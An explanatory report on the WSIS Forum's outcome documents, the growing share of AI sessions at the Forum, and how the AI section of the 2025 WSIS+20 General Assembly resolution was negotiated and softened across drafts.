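# WSIS Forum outcome documents and the WSIS+20 review's turn to AI

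## What is the WSIS Forum, and what are its outcome documents?

The WSIS Forum is an annual United Nations meeting in Geneva on digital technology and development. WSIS stands for the World Summit on the Information Society, which governments held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, hosts the Forum with the Swiss government and organises the programme with three other UN bodies: UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture; UNDP, the development programme; and UNCTAD, which deals with trade and development.

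After each Forum, ITU publishes a set of outcome documents. The longest is a compilation of reports that organisers wrote about their own sessions, and no government negotiated it. The UN also uses "outcome document" for the resolution that states negotiated and the General Assembly adopted in December 2025, at the end of its twenty-year review of the summit (WSIS+20). A line about AI attributed to "the WSIS outcome document" could therefore come from either the session reports or the resolution.

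### The summit and what grew out of it

ITU's *Final Briefing of the Open Consultation Process* (2026) traces the process back to the agency's own 1998 conference in Minneapolis. In 2001, the General Assembly endorsed the plan for a summit. *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a late-2026 retrospective from the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, covers what followed. Its writer was lead author of a UN report on the summit's first twenty years. Governments argued hard over internet governance and how to finance networks in developing countries. They compromised on a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action in Geneva, then on the Tunis Agenda two years later. About 15 per cent of people used the internet at the time.

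The work falls under eleven themes, called action lines and numbered C1 to C11. C2 is infrastructure, C5 is security and C10 is ethics. C7, on applications, has eight parts (e-health, e-agriculture, e-government and so on), so in practice there are 18 areas, none of which is AI. One or more UN bodies lead each area. The Food and Agriculture Organization leads e-agriculture, for instance, and UNESCO leads ethics. The APC retrospective describes the lines as areas for discussion and policy rather than new institutions, and they have little administrative structure behind them.

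The meetings on the action lines and related events were first held as a cluster in 2006. Since 2009, ITU has hosted the cluster as the annual WSIS Forum, in collaboration with more than 40 UN entities. The 2024 and 2025 editions were called the "WSIS+20 High-Level Event". The 2026 edition, from 6 to 10 July, returned to the name "WSIS Forum".

The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a separate yearly meeting. Participants in a 2025 session on the two forums made a rough distinction between them, saying that the WSIS Forum attracts more practitioners and the IGF more policy debate. Their remark appears in a report by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee in ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025).

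Two other bodies are involved in the follow-up. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) reviews progress on the summit's decisions. It published the review report that preceded WSIS+20, and UN agencies must now submit several papers to it, including a review of the indicators for measuring digital development, due in 2027. The United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) coordinates the agencies. It dates from 2006 and has 31 members and 21 observers. ITU is its permanent secretariat and also its chair for 2026–2027. UNGIS formally meets each year for an hour at high level and an hour and a half at working level. At the 2025 working-level meeting, UNITAR, the UN's training institute, asked for more time. UNESCO replied that members had also met online several times.

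### Who writes the documents

The Outcome Document is the longest, at 376 pages in ITU's 2025 edition, which is still marked "draft". Session organisers supply the reports, usually under headings for key issues, tangible outcomes and recommendations, and the WSIS secretariat at ITU compiles them. ITU states in a disclaimer at the front that it "does not hold any responsibility for the outcomes provided by the organizers".

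ITU's *Outcome Document* (2015) and *WSIS Forum 2016 Outcome Document* (2016) open with nearly the same warning as the current documents, but they describe their contents as "session descriptions and panellists", where ITU now writes "outcomes". The older volumes may therefore contain more of what organisers planned than of what happened in the sessions.

Another reason for caution is how quickly the outcome documents can be compiled. ITU's *Guidelines for Workshop/Session Organisers* (2019) gave organisers until the Thursday of the Forum week to send their reports, or two hours after the end of a Friday session. The finished document was promised for the closing ceremony that same Friday, which left little time to check it. ITU's *Guidelines for Workshop Organisers* (2020) allowed two weeks after each online session. Under both sets of guidelines, a session without a report would not appear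 among the outcomes.

The 2026 Outcome Document has taken longer. Two weeks after the Forum closed, ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026) still listed it as "Available Soon". It is unclear whether it has come out since.

The Chair's Summary is much shorter and appears first. A minister chairs each Forum (Solly Malatsi of South Africa in 2025, Raafat Hendy of Egypt in 2026) and presents the summary of the week's discussions at the closing ceremony. It is the chair's account, and no one negotiates its wording.

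ITU's *High-Level Outcomes and Executive Brief* (2025) is more than 200 pages long. It covers the part of the programme for ministers, regulators and other senior guests, which consisted of two roundtables and 13 panels under the title "Leaders TalkX". Civil society, business, universities and the technical community nominate the moderators, who in 2025 included people from the International Chamber of Commerce, APC and the French domain registry Afnic. In 2016 the moderators also wrote the session summaries. The sessions took place on 3 and 4 May, and the moderators had a draft of WSIS Forum's *High Level Track Policy Sessions* (2016) ready on 5 May.

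ITU has a stake in some of what it publishes about the Forum. The summary of the 2025 ministers' roundtable includes a recommendation that the agency "maintain its leadership role in implementing the WSIS process". The ministers may well have wanted that, but ITU hosts the Forum, leads several action lines and runs the secretariat of UNGIS, so it is hardly a neutral source on support for itself. ITU counted 78 ministers and deputies at the 2026 Forum and eight at that year's roundtable, so "ministers called for" in its account of the roundtable refers to eight people at most.

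ITU also posts individual session reports on its website. The Outcome Document is based on these reports, which look unedited. For example, ICC BASIS/USCIB's *2nd Business Roundtable* (2026), from two business groups, is dated "July 8, 20206".

The Stocktaking report draws on a different source, ITU's international repository of digital projects. ITU invites governments, companies and others to add their projects each year, and says the repository held more than 21,000 by June 2026. The WSIS Prizes, part of the same exercise, drew 1,595 submissions and 2.2 million votes in 2026. Projects are listed because someone submitted them, and winning a prize depends partly on how well a project's backers can turn out votes. The 2026 global report was also still unpublished in late July.

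### One session, from proposal to page 286

ITU's *Preparatory Process* (2025) describes the "open consultation process" that ITU ran for the 2025 Forum, with five meetings between November 2024 and June 2025. Any stakeholder could fill in a form, propose themes and request a session. The organisers built the programme from more than 200 submissions.

One submission came from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on human rights in the technology sector. Its *Suggestions for the WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025* proposes a session with Global Partners Digital titled "Multistakeholderism: from principles to practice". (Multistakeholderism means giving companies, civil society and technical experts a place beside governments.) The session's description is marked "TBC". According to the form, the secretariat may merge similar sessions, and refusing a merger lowers an applicant's chances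 of acceptance. Applicants can also use the form to offer to sponsor a coffee break, a reception or the Forum itself, which depends on outside money each year.

By July the proposal had become Session 207. ITU's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) shows it scheduled for Thursday 10 July, 15:00 to 15:45, in Room G. The entry includes a full description and links to four action lines, and it lists five panellists, among them an Australian government official and a director of the Internet Society. Digital Watch's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), an outside summary of the session, records the Internet Society's Carl Gahnberg arguing that multistakeholder governance is a principle and should not become a rigid model.

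Page 286 of the Outcome Document, the entry for Session 207, contains only a heading, a date and a link to the agenda. The session is also missing from *Session Outcomes*, the list of reports on ITU's website, so its organisers probably never sent one. The list has 100 reports, for an event with at least twice as many sessions. Some of the gap is harmless, because ceremonies and receptions need no report and the Leaders TalkX panels have their own volume. Still, a subject can be discussed in a full room at the Forum and appear in the document only as a session title.

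Some companies report on their own sessions in the Outcome Document. HiNounou, a health technology company, ran a session on AI and healthy ageing. Under "Agreements & Commitments", its three-page report listed the company's own partnership with the government of Turkmenistan to pilot HiNounou products. RealTyme, a secure-communications firm, ran a session on whether governments should have access to encrypted messages. The outcomes it reported included the introduction of its own support model and the panel's endorsement of "sovereign platforms" over consumer apps. Both reports may be accurate, but in the Outcome Document they look just like the reports from UN agencies.

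One of the 2019 rules may be another source of bias. ITU asked organisers to keep "defamatory comments, criticism, or inappropriate language" out of their sessions. If the rule still applies, it may help explain why so many of the reports are so agreeable, although it does not stop all complaint. The Brazilian report from 2025 lists a lack of diversity and weak collaboration among the gaps in the WSIS framework.

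### The attendance figures

Comparing ITU's attendance forecasts with the figures it later reports is a simple test of how carefully these papers are prepared. The agency makes its forecasts in the spring, as in *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 4th Meeting Multistakeholder Open Consultation Process* (2025).

| Where the figure appears | Participants | Countries | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, April 2025 | 4,000+ | 150+ | no figure |
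| 2025 Outcome Document, introduction | over 11,000, on site and remote | 160 | around 200 |
| 2025 Outcome Document, participation page | over 11,000 in the halls, "many more" online | 169 | nearly 250 |
| Forecast, June 2026 | 4,000+ | 160+ | 550+ |
| *Highlights and Outcomes*, July 2026 | 12,000, on site and remote | 177 | over 250 |

The two middle rows come from the same document, five pages apart. The session counts may differ because the higher one includes exhibitions, ceremonies and social events. The participant counts are harder to reconcile. In the introduction, ITU counts 11,000 participants for the Forum alone, including people who joined remotely. On the participation page, the 11,000 are people who attended in person, across both the Forum and the AI for Good Global Summit, ITU's own AI event, held in the same conference centre that week. A press clipping a few pages later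 also describes 11,000 as the combined total for both events, which settles that part of the discrepancy.

The 2026 figure is broader still, covering the Forum, AI for Good and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so comparing 11,000 with 12,000 doesn't show whether the Forum grew. The best guide to the Forum's own size is the organisers' forecast of 4,000 or more, but this is weak evidence because they also forecast 550 sessions for 2026 and later counted about 250.

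### A report is not a resolution

For a General Assembly resolution, by contrast, diplomats circulate a draft, governments negotiate its wording, and the text goes forward when enough of them can accept it. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 by consensus on 17 December 2025, so governments agreed to accept every phrase in it. The resolution is not legally binding on states, but it assigns tasks to UN bodies. The APC retrospective, whose writer advised on the drafting, calls it "largely rhetorical and aspirational" and adds that this was what was feasible.

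The word "consensus" also appears in the Forum's reports, with a much weaker meaning. When the Brazilian organisers recorded "a consensus from the session" that the IGF needed strengthening, they meant that the people in the room agreed. The African Union, the European Union and the UN human rights office reported from their own session that the diplomats steering the WSIS+20 negotiations had committed to stronger human rights language in the first draft. This is useful to anyone following the talks, but it is the organisers' account of a promise about a draft, and only the resolution establishes what states accepted.

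Factual claims about AI in the outcome documents also need support from outside those documents. In its session report, the International Labour Organization stated that 25 per cent of jobs are exposed to generative AI and 3.3 per cent face full automation, but it gave no method or reference. The figures may be sound, but nobody at the Forum reviewed them, so the support for them has to come from the organisation's research.

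The documents are much better evidence of what participants chose to discuss. Organisations proposed the sessions, wrote the titles and sent speakers to Geneva, so counting the titles from year to year shows how the topics they chose changed. But the sample is skewed towards sponsors and international organisations. All 13 "Partner's Insight" sessions in the 2025 programme went to sponsors of the event, including the United Arab Emirates and the consultancy EY. About half of the submissions from Western Europe came from the headquarters of international organisations.

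## How much of the Forum is now about AI, and why?

About one in five session titles at the 2025 Forum mentioned AI. Fewer than one in ten did in 2019 and 2023, and only one title did in each of 2017 and 2018. Most of the new AI sessions came from companies, universities, governments and civil society groups rather than the UN agencies that run the Forum. The new sessions were mainly about using AI and its effects on work, news and inclusion, and fewer were about how to govern it.

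### Counting the titles

These figures come from the tables of contents of the Outcome Documents. A title counts if it contains "AI", "artificial intelligence" or the French equivalent. Mentions of AI in organisers' names don't count, and neither do titles that mention only machine learning, robots or autonomous vehicles. The totals leave out exhibitions, prize ceremonies and social events. They are approximate because the contents pages list a few sessions twice and run others together.

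ITU's *WSIS Forum 2017 Outcome Document* (2017) contains one AI title, "Cybersecurity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", from the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a body for computing professionals. ITU's *WSIS Forum 2018 Outcome Document* (2018) also contains one, "AI For Good Global Summit", which is the name of ITU's own AI conference. ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019 Outcome Document* (2019) and *WSIS Forum 2023 Outcome Document* (2023) each contain 12, and the document that ITU compiled for 2025 contains 34.

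| Edition | AI titles | Sessions listed (approx.) | Share | High-level dialogues naming AI | Action-line meetings naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 115 | 1% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 15 |
| 2018 | 1 | 95 | 1% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
| 2019 | 12 | 140 | 9% | 2 of 6 | 2 of 13 |
| 2023 | 12 | 148 | 8% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 15 |
| 2025 | 34 | 174 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 16 |

The 2025 figure includes two French titles and one doubtful case, a Jamaican session whose title mentions AI only in the phrase "National AI Taska Force" (the spelling is ITU's). Without that session the count is 33. A looser rule that also counts titles that mention machine learning, robots or autonomous systems gives 1, 2, 14, 13 and 36, so the pattern holds under either rule.

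The 2024 count of AI sessions is only a minimum. ITU's *Agenda and Programme* lists four sessions with AI titles by the Tuesday afternoon of a five-day event, on generative AI, the civil service, energy and disinformation. A draft agenda from March 2024 lists another, on AI in cities (ITU, 2024). The count therefore can't show whether the jump came in 2024 or 2025, and it has a gap from 2020 to 2022.

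Titles also miss some of the discussion. The 2018 Forum had only one AI title, but at its opening both questions listed for Karen Bartleson of IEEE, the engineers' association, were about AI and autonomous systems.

### Who proposed the AI sessions

UN bodies organised or co-organised five of the 12 AI sessions in 2023 and eight of the 34 in 2025. AI sessions with no UN organiser rose from seven to 26. The meetings on the action lines, which UN agencies lead, hardly changed.

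Twelve of the 34 AI titles in 2025 were in a special track on emerging technologies, where they made up most of the programme. Five of the sponsors' 13 "Partner's Insight" sessions also named AI, about twice the rate for the Forum as a whole. The United Arab Emirates presented an "AI-native blueprint" for government, and the consultancy EY discussed how to assess AI systems.

AI was less visible at the top of the programme. None of the ten high-level dialogues in 2025 had AI in its title, nor did any of the nine Leaders TalkX panels listed in the table of contents. The dialogues covered subjects such as school connectivity, submarine cables and space. Those listed for 2026 did not name AI either. But in 2019, two of the six dialogues were "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" and "What would it take to trust AI?" One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that ITU now leaves its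 flagship AI sessions to AI for Good, which takes place in the same week.

Ministers have nevertheless given AI more attention. The three topics of their 2023 roundtable were the UN's development goals, the Global Digital Compact and space. A year later, according to ITU's *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes of the WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event*, ministers wanted the WSIS process to adapt to and integrate technologies such as AI.

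By 2026 ministers' requests were more specific. *Chair's Summary for the WSIS 2026 Forum* (Hendy, 2026) reports that they warned of a growing gap in access to AI. They asked for compute sharing (shared access to the processors that AI needs) and blended finance, in which public or donor money draws in private investment. They also wanted countries' systems to work together without being identical. The summary does not specify who would share computing power with whom or who would pay for it.

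### Uses, rules and effects

Judging by their titles, 11 of the 34 AI sessions in 2025 were about uses of AI. King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia had one on controlling the movement of sand in cities and on farmland. Others dealt with health, finance and public services.

Eight sessions were clearly about rules, standards or ethics. They included one on human rights in AI standards, co-organised by ITU and the UN human rights office, and one on regulation in French-speaking countries. The other 15 are harder to classify, but most were about AI's effects on news, work and inclusion. This classification is rough because a session with "harnessing AI" in its title may well have also covered regulation.

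AI governance was on the agenda before generative AI. In 2019, Singapore won a WSIS Prize in the ethics category for its AI governance and ethics initiatives.

### What the chairs reported

The Chair's Summaries treat AI differently each year. ITU's *Chair's Summary* (2024), from the year Albert Rösti of Switzerland chaired the Forum, has a section on AI and warns against setting up too many AI and digital governance processes. The argument is that every new process needs delegates and expertise, and small and developing countries cannot staff them all, so such "governance inflation" would leave them with less influence even if every meeting were open to them.

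The summary's remedy is to use the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum as "convergence points" for the various processes. Switzerland, which co-hosts the WSIS Forum, had an obvious interest in that answer, but the concern about staffing is reasonable.

Malatsi's *Chair's Summary* (2025) discusses AI under headings including culture, youth, media and ethics. Parts of the text closely follow the 2024 summary. Both have a passage on "digital diversity" in the cultural sector, call for renewed attention to the links between data, information and knowledge, and describe a gap in institutional capacity. A concern that appears in both years may be there because someone reused the earlier text.

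Hendy's two-page summary for 2026 has five main messages. AI comes second, after digital inclusion and ahead of digital finance, young people and the gender divide. The message is that AI "must serve development", with examples from health, education and agriculture.

Several concerns recur across the three years:

- **Language and data.** AI models learn from material in digital form, so they have little to learn from where a language or culture has left few digital records. ITU's 2024 summary warns that the heritage of whole communities could be missing from the knowledge that AI passes on. Malatsi makes the same point about unrepresentative training data, and young participants in 2025 presented AI tools in African languages. Hendy calls for support for local languages and data.
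- **Skills.** All three chairs ask for more training, and the first two add that institutions need it as well as individuals.
- **Computing power and money.** The 2024 text lists "market monopolies" among the immediate risks of AI. In 2025 the complaint was that poorer countries lack infrastructure, and in 2026 it had become the ministers' request for compute sharing and investment.

The summaries give less space to AI's environmental impact, although ITU reports that in 2024 UNGIS, the UN's coordinating group, discussed a plan to measure it.

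ITU's secretariat has gone further than the chairs, stating that AI "dominated discussions, but with a development lens". The "development lens" fits the evidence well, but "dominated" is too strong. Four in five titles did not mention AI in 2025, and the 2026 chair called digital inclusion "our central priority".

Connectivity also stayed on the programme. Eight session titles in 2019 were about broadband or connecting people, compared with five in 2023 and seven in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of sessions on AI nearly tripled while the number on connectivity held steady, although each connectivity session now competes with more AI sessions for an audience.

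### Severe and long-term risks

The summaries contain very little about the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The clearest reference is in ITU's 2024 summary, which describes recent governance debates as concerned with risks "from long-term ones to immediate risks". It gives examples of the immediate risks (inequality, jobs, teaching, monopolies) but none of the long-term ones. It also calls for more urgency about the combination of AI with neurotechnology, which it links to human autonomy and dignity.

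In 2025 Malatsi drew attention to AI-powered cyberattacks, deepfakes and digital fraud in a passage about protecting users and children online. Hendy asks that AI be "safe, trusted, and inclusive" but does not say what it should be safe from.

None of the 34 AI session titles in 2025 mentions catastrophe, loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The most alarming AI title in the five editions is probably "The Rise of the Machines: Will AI Destroy Your Job?", from 2023. Speakers may have raised more serious dangers in sessions with milder titles.

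### Why the number rose

Generative AI is the most obvious cause, and ITU credited it in its 2024 summary with accelerating attention to AI among governments and international bodies. The timing is consistent with this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the 2023 Forum opened on 13 March. ITU closed submissions for the 2019 Forum about two months before the event. If it kept to a similar timetable in 2023, organisers had only a few weeks to react to ChatGPT, which would explain why there were no more AI titles that year than in 2019. Only one of the 2023 titles mentioned generative AI.

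It can't explain the earlier jump, from one title in 2018 to 12 in 2019, when AI was part of a general enthusiasm for new technology. ITU's introduction to the 2019 document listed AI with the Internet of Things, blockchain and 5G as emerging technologies. Blockchain and 5G had three titles each that year and none in 2025, while interest in AI lasted.

The programme also depends on what participants propose in the consultations. ITU received more than 250 submissions for 2019 and more than 200 for 2025, so the extra AI sessions did not come from a larger pool of proposals. The 2025 Outcome Document breaks the submissions down by region and type of organisation but not by topic, so readers cannot tell how many AI proposals the secretariat merged or turned away.

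Some of the rise may be relabelling. Rwanda's session was called "Harnessing emerging technologies for the achievement of the Sustainable Development Goals: Role of Government" in 2023 and "Harnessing AI to achieve the UN Sustainable Development Goals: Role of Governments" in 2025. The health technology company HiNounou moved from "the best ICTs innovation" for elderly parents to "AI Use Cases" for longer healthy lives. It has become easy to write a proposal with AI in its name, though the products may have changed as well as the titles.

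The third likely cause is that the Forum has shared its week with the AI for Good summit in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The summit brings people who work on AI to Geneva, where they can also propose or attend a Forum session. The overlap could instead reduce the number of AI sessions at the Forum, if AI specialists take their sessions to the summit. The shared weeks began just after the boom in generative AI, so the title count cannot separate the two causes.

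The overlap also affects the summaries. The AI section of the 2024 text draws on AI for Good and on the UN's AI Governance Day, held during the summit, as well as on the Forum, so its account of what "the past week" showed is only partly about the Forum.

### Attendance in the shared weeks

ITU reported more than 2,500 participants on site and more than 800 online in 2018. It counted more than 3,000 people in 2019 and more than 2,700 in 2023. The 2023 figure includes remote participants.

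ITU gives attendance figures for both the Forum alone and the two events combined only for 2024, the first year the Forum shared a week with AI for Good. ITU's *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes* reports more than 4,000 Forum participants, 3,000 of them in person. The chair's summary reports more than 8,000 participants for the two events together, 6,000 of them in person. The Forum therefore accounted for about half, or somewhat more if the combined total doesn't double-count people who attended both.

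Even these figures are shaky. The chair's summary mentions "thousands more" online, while its own footnote already includes 2,000 remote participants in the 8,000.

By ITU's count, the Forum grew by roughly half between 2023 and 2024. AI for Good may have contributed, but 2024 was also the first of two anniversary years, and a UN review was approaching. The later totals cover the combined events, so they don't show how many people came for AI.

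## What does the WSIS+20 resolution say about AI, and how was it agreed?

The WSIS+20 resolution has a four-paragraph section on AI, mostly about giving developing countries better access to AI tools, training and computing power. Only one paragraph assigns a task to a named body and sets a date for it to report back. The section places no safety duties on states or on the companies that build AI.

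The AI section is a departure for WSIS. The ten-year review, resolution 70/125 of 2015, had no such section. In comments on the first draft of the new resolution, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET, 2025) said that separate sections on AI and data broke with the "technology-neutral" approach of WSIS. Governments refer back to 70/125 elsewhere in the new resolution, for example on security training and internet governance, but the only earlier agreement they cite on AI is the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

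### What the four paragraphs commit anyone to

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) has 127 paragraphs, and its AI section is paragraphs 84 to 87. The importance of each paragraph depends largely on its verb.

In paragraph 84, governments "note" the Compact's approaches to international AI governance. In UN drafting, noting something means recording that it exists without approving or disapproving of it. A government that dislikes the Compact can therefore accept the paragraph, which adds nothing to what states agreed in 2024.

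In paragraph 85, governments "encourage" international partnerships to offer training and widen access to open AI models, open training data and computing power, but the text doesn't require anyone in particular to form one. Governments then say, more firmly, that they "will" use existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms to build AI skills and ease access to AI applications in developing countries. This is the closest the section comes to a promise, though it has no budget, deadline or target.

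The main task is in paragraph 86, where governments "call upon" the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a group of UN bodies, to map the UN's existing AI training and to identify and address gaps. They want this done through measures including research programmes and a fellowship for government officials, with a focus on developing countries. They also ask the group to report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. "Call upon" does not make this an order, but UN agencies have good reason to respond to an appeal from the General Assembly.

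Paragraph 87 covers two bodies that follow from the Compact. Governments "note" the Scientific Panel, which assesses AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and "welcome" the Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI governance. "Welcome" expresses more approval than "note". The sentence on the Panel is garbled, because governments note "the establishment" of "the work that is under way to establish" it. The first phrase was added in December, and the second was not removed.

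### AI in the rest of the resolution

Three other paragraphs mention AI by name. Paragraph 17 lists open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data, provided they comply with privacy and other laws. The UN General Assembly's draft of 7 November 2025 also required such goods to "do no harm", but the final text omits those words.

In paragraph 34, governments expect AI, robotics and automation to displace some jobs and create others, and say they are "determined" that these technologies should complement human labour. In paragraph 43, they express concern about the energy and water that digital technology uses, and name the rapid growth of AI as one cause. The November draft had mentioned energy but not water, and neither version set a limit on AI's consumption.

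The resolution comes closest to addressing severe risks in paragraph 13, which doesn't mention AI. In it, governments recognise that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that humans need to oversee technology. This wording was in the first draft. Negotiators later added a sentence on taking a "human-centric approach" from the design of a technology to its use.

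### How the drafts changed

Two ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, led the negotiations. They issued the first version, or "zero draft", on 29 August 2025, according to *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. By mid-October they had received more than 90 written comments, one of the ambassadors said at a consultation transcribed by UN DESA, the UN department coordinating the review. Revised drafts followed on 7 November and on 3, 11 and 13 December. The AI section then received only small edits before the Assembly adopted it on 17 December.

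The biggest cut came early, by 7 November, when the AI section lost its opening paragraph. In the zero draft, available from ITU, that paragraph acknowledged concerns about "potential negative impacts on employment, labour, the environment, human rights and information integrity". The resolution still mentions jobs and energy use in connection with AI elsewhere, so the main loss was the direct link from AI to human rights and reliable information. The final text has paragraphs on both, but they refer to digital technologies in general.

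The wording on AI was softened late, between the UN General Assembly's drafts of 11 and 13 December. In the first, governments still "reaffirm" the Compact's "approach" to AI and "welcome" the Panel. The second replaces both verbs with "note" and changes "approach" to "approaches", which sounds less like one agreed policy.

Most of the additions were about access. High-performance computing was added on 7 November, and open models, training data and computing power were added in the UN General Assembly's draft of 3 December. The zero draft had also included a call for "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel, but that phrase was removed in November.

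The final text has weaker labour protections than the November draft. The draft listed "professional, clerical and manual" work among the roles that AI might displace, and included a clause on "safeguarding employment rights and welfare". The final text refers only to "some roles" and omits the clause.

### What governments and others wanted

The United States objected most widely. In its written comments of October 2025, it marked the AI section and every paragraph in it "USA reserve", which meant it was withholding agreement for the time being, and gave no reasons. It also proposed describing AI's expected impacts as "beneficial", and having governments "recall" the Compact's approach rather than reaffirm it and "acknowledge" the Panel rather than welcome it. The final text uses "note", which is at least as noncommittal as either verb, but this didn't satisfy the United States.

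Canada and Australia (2025) also proposed using the word "note" for the Panel, which they wanted to focus on synthesising existing research. Unlike the United States, they were content to reaffirm the Compact's approach. They had more influence on the jobs paragraph. They suggested adding that AI would create "new employment opportunities and skill demands", and the phrase appears in both the November draft and the resolution.

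The European Union's main concern was human rights. It wanted international AI governance "firmly anchored in human rights", with transparency, fairness and accountability central to how developers design and deploy AI. It also proposed describing "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and citing UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The final AI section includes none of these proposals.

The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for a much longer section that included technology transfer and steps towards a global fund for AI training. Digital Watch's *UNGA High-level meeting on WSIS+20 review* records that Iraq, speaking for the bloc at the end of the process, complained that the text did not adequately address how automation and AI affect work, although developing countries had asked for this. The cuts to the jobs paragraph support that complaint.

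At the same meeting, UNESCO said AI must serve humanity through education, culture and science. The UN human rights office called for a rights-based approach to digital governance, with accountability and impact assessments. Both positions are broader than anything in the AI section.

Civil society groups were fairly hopeful at first. The Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS's *Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025) called the zero draft an improvement on the preceding paper, and APC welcomed its attention to uneven human rights protection and environmental harm. By December, IT for Change, a group critical of the technology industry, was making far more ambitious requests, for an international AI constitution and a mechanism for assessing new technologies. Four months after the resolution passed, the rights group Derechos Digitales was still asking for rights-based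 AI governance and human oversight in its *Contribution to the open Consultation about the WSIS Forum 2026 event programme* (2026).

### The dispute over the fellowship

The fellowship went through more versions than any other part of the AI section. It began as one of two requests to the UN Secretary-General and ended as part of a broader task for UN agencies.

| Draft | Who should act | Verb | What they should do | Limits |
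|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Secretary-General | "request" | Set up a research programme and a fellowship for officials | Existing resources |
| 7 November | Secretary-General | "request" | The same, with the research programme supporting the Scientific Panel | Existing resources |
| 3 December | Inter-agency group | "request" | Set up a research fellowship and a fellowship for officials | Existing resources |
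| 11 December | Action line facilitators and inter-agency group | "encourage" | Map existing training, then fill gaps with a research fellowship and "targeted" training for officials | Existing mandates and resources |
| 13 December and final text | Inter-agency group, consulting the facilitators | "call upon" | Map existing training, then fill gaps with a fellowship for officials and research programmes | Existing capacities |

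The proposal was weakest in the 11 December draft, which dropped the fellowship for officials and weakened the verb to "encourage". The 13 December draft restored the fellowship with a stronger verb, but also made the wording on the Compact and the Panel less warm. Negotiators may have traded one change for the other, but this is a guess based only on the timing.

Supporters valued the fellowship as training. Mexico backed both it and the research programme, according to CADE's *Mexico’s WSIS+20 input backs permanent IGF and rights-based digital policy*. India welcomed the fellowship at the adoption session as a possible benefit to the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The reason given in the zero draft was that officials, especially from developing countries, need technical knowledge to take a meaningful part in international talks on AI. Training directly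 addresses this staffing problem, which the 2024 Forum chair had also described.

The worry about duplication appears more clearly in officials' comments than in states' positions. UN ODET wrote that the two new programmes "should not duplicate or preempt" the follow-up to the Secretary-General's July 2025 report on paying for AI training. ODET has an interest here, because its job includes supporting the Compact, which had requested that report. Concettina Cassa, an official at Italy's digital agency, asked more generally for new AI proposals to be coherent with existing initiatives. The United States and the European Union reserved their positions on the two programmes, but neither explained why in its written comments, so they may have had other objections, such as cost.

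Mapping existing training before adding more sensibly addresses the concern about duplication. The final text provides no new funding, but it does not rule it out either, since the December changes removed the words "existing resources". The Secretariat estimated that the whole resolution would cost $1,429,100, with almost 90 per cent for the department that hosts the Internet Governance Forum. Digital Watch's breakdown has no item for the fellowship.

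### Objections at adoption

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but several governments then distanced themselves from parts of it. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary published on an internet industry site, describes restrained applause and governments that were "equally unhappy" with the text.

The United States objected directly to the AI section. It opposed any reference to the Compact or the Scientific Panel, which are the subjects of paragraph 84 and half of paragraph 87, and warned against a bureaucratic approach to AI governance, but it still joined the consensus. One of the most important AI powers is therefore on record as opposing any mention of the Panel, even though the resolution only notes that the Panel exists.

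Other states' objections were mostly about different subjects. Russia dissociated itself from paragraphs on human rights, information integrity and the UN human rights office. Argentina distanced itself from the UN's 2030 development agenda, and Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria objected to language on gender or sexual health. India, Israel, Iran and the G77 also complained that the last stage of the talks lacked transparency. The verbs in the text on AI were changed at that stage, four days before adoption.

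### Should the section have covered safety?

The AI section places no safety duties on developers, such as testing models before release, reporting serious incidents or keeping dangerous systems off the market, and it does not require states to impose them. During the consultations, the European University Institute had urged negotiators in a policy brief to treat development, human rights and global safety together (EUI, 2025), but the AI section mainly covers development.

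Other parts of the resolution do give states and developers responsibilities. In paragraph 70, governments commit themselves to safeguards against harm to human rights from digital and emerging technologies, including oversight and remedies. In paragraph 71, they call on companies to build respect for human rights into the design, development and use of these technologies, and to provide redress for abuses. Both paragraphs cover AI, although neither names it. They would apply to a hiring system that discriminates, for example, but they are much less useful against a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because they set no standard for testing what a model can do.

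The case for leaving safety out is that WSIS is a development process. A third of the world's population was still offline when governments adopted the resolution, and closing that gap is a central aim of the review. Diplomats working on school connectivity and broadband prices are not obviously the right people to write rules for testing advanced models. The UN had already assigned the assessment of AI risks to the Scientific Panel, and a second set of UN risk assessments would create the duplication many participants wanted to avoid.

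That is a good reason for not writing technical standards into this resolution, but a weaker one for saying so little about harm, since the zero draft included a paragraph on AI's harms under the same development mandate. The Panel cannot fill the gap alone, because it can assess a risk but cannot oblige a company or a government to act on it. Stronger wording would also have needed the consent of the United States, which had reserved its position on every AI paragraph, including the ones on training.

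## How do WSIS, the Global Digital Compact and AI for Good divide the work on AI?

The Global Digital Compact led to the UN's two new bodies for AI governance, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Under WSIS, UN agencies run projects and a commission reviews their progress each year. AI for Good, ITU's own platform, showcases uses of AI, offers training and does preparatory work for technical standards. None of the three can impose rules on a government or an AI company. Their work overlaps in practice, because all three deal with training and ITU has a prominent role in each.

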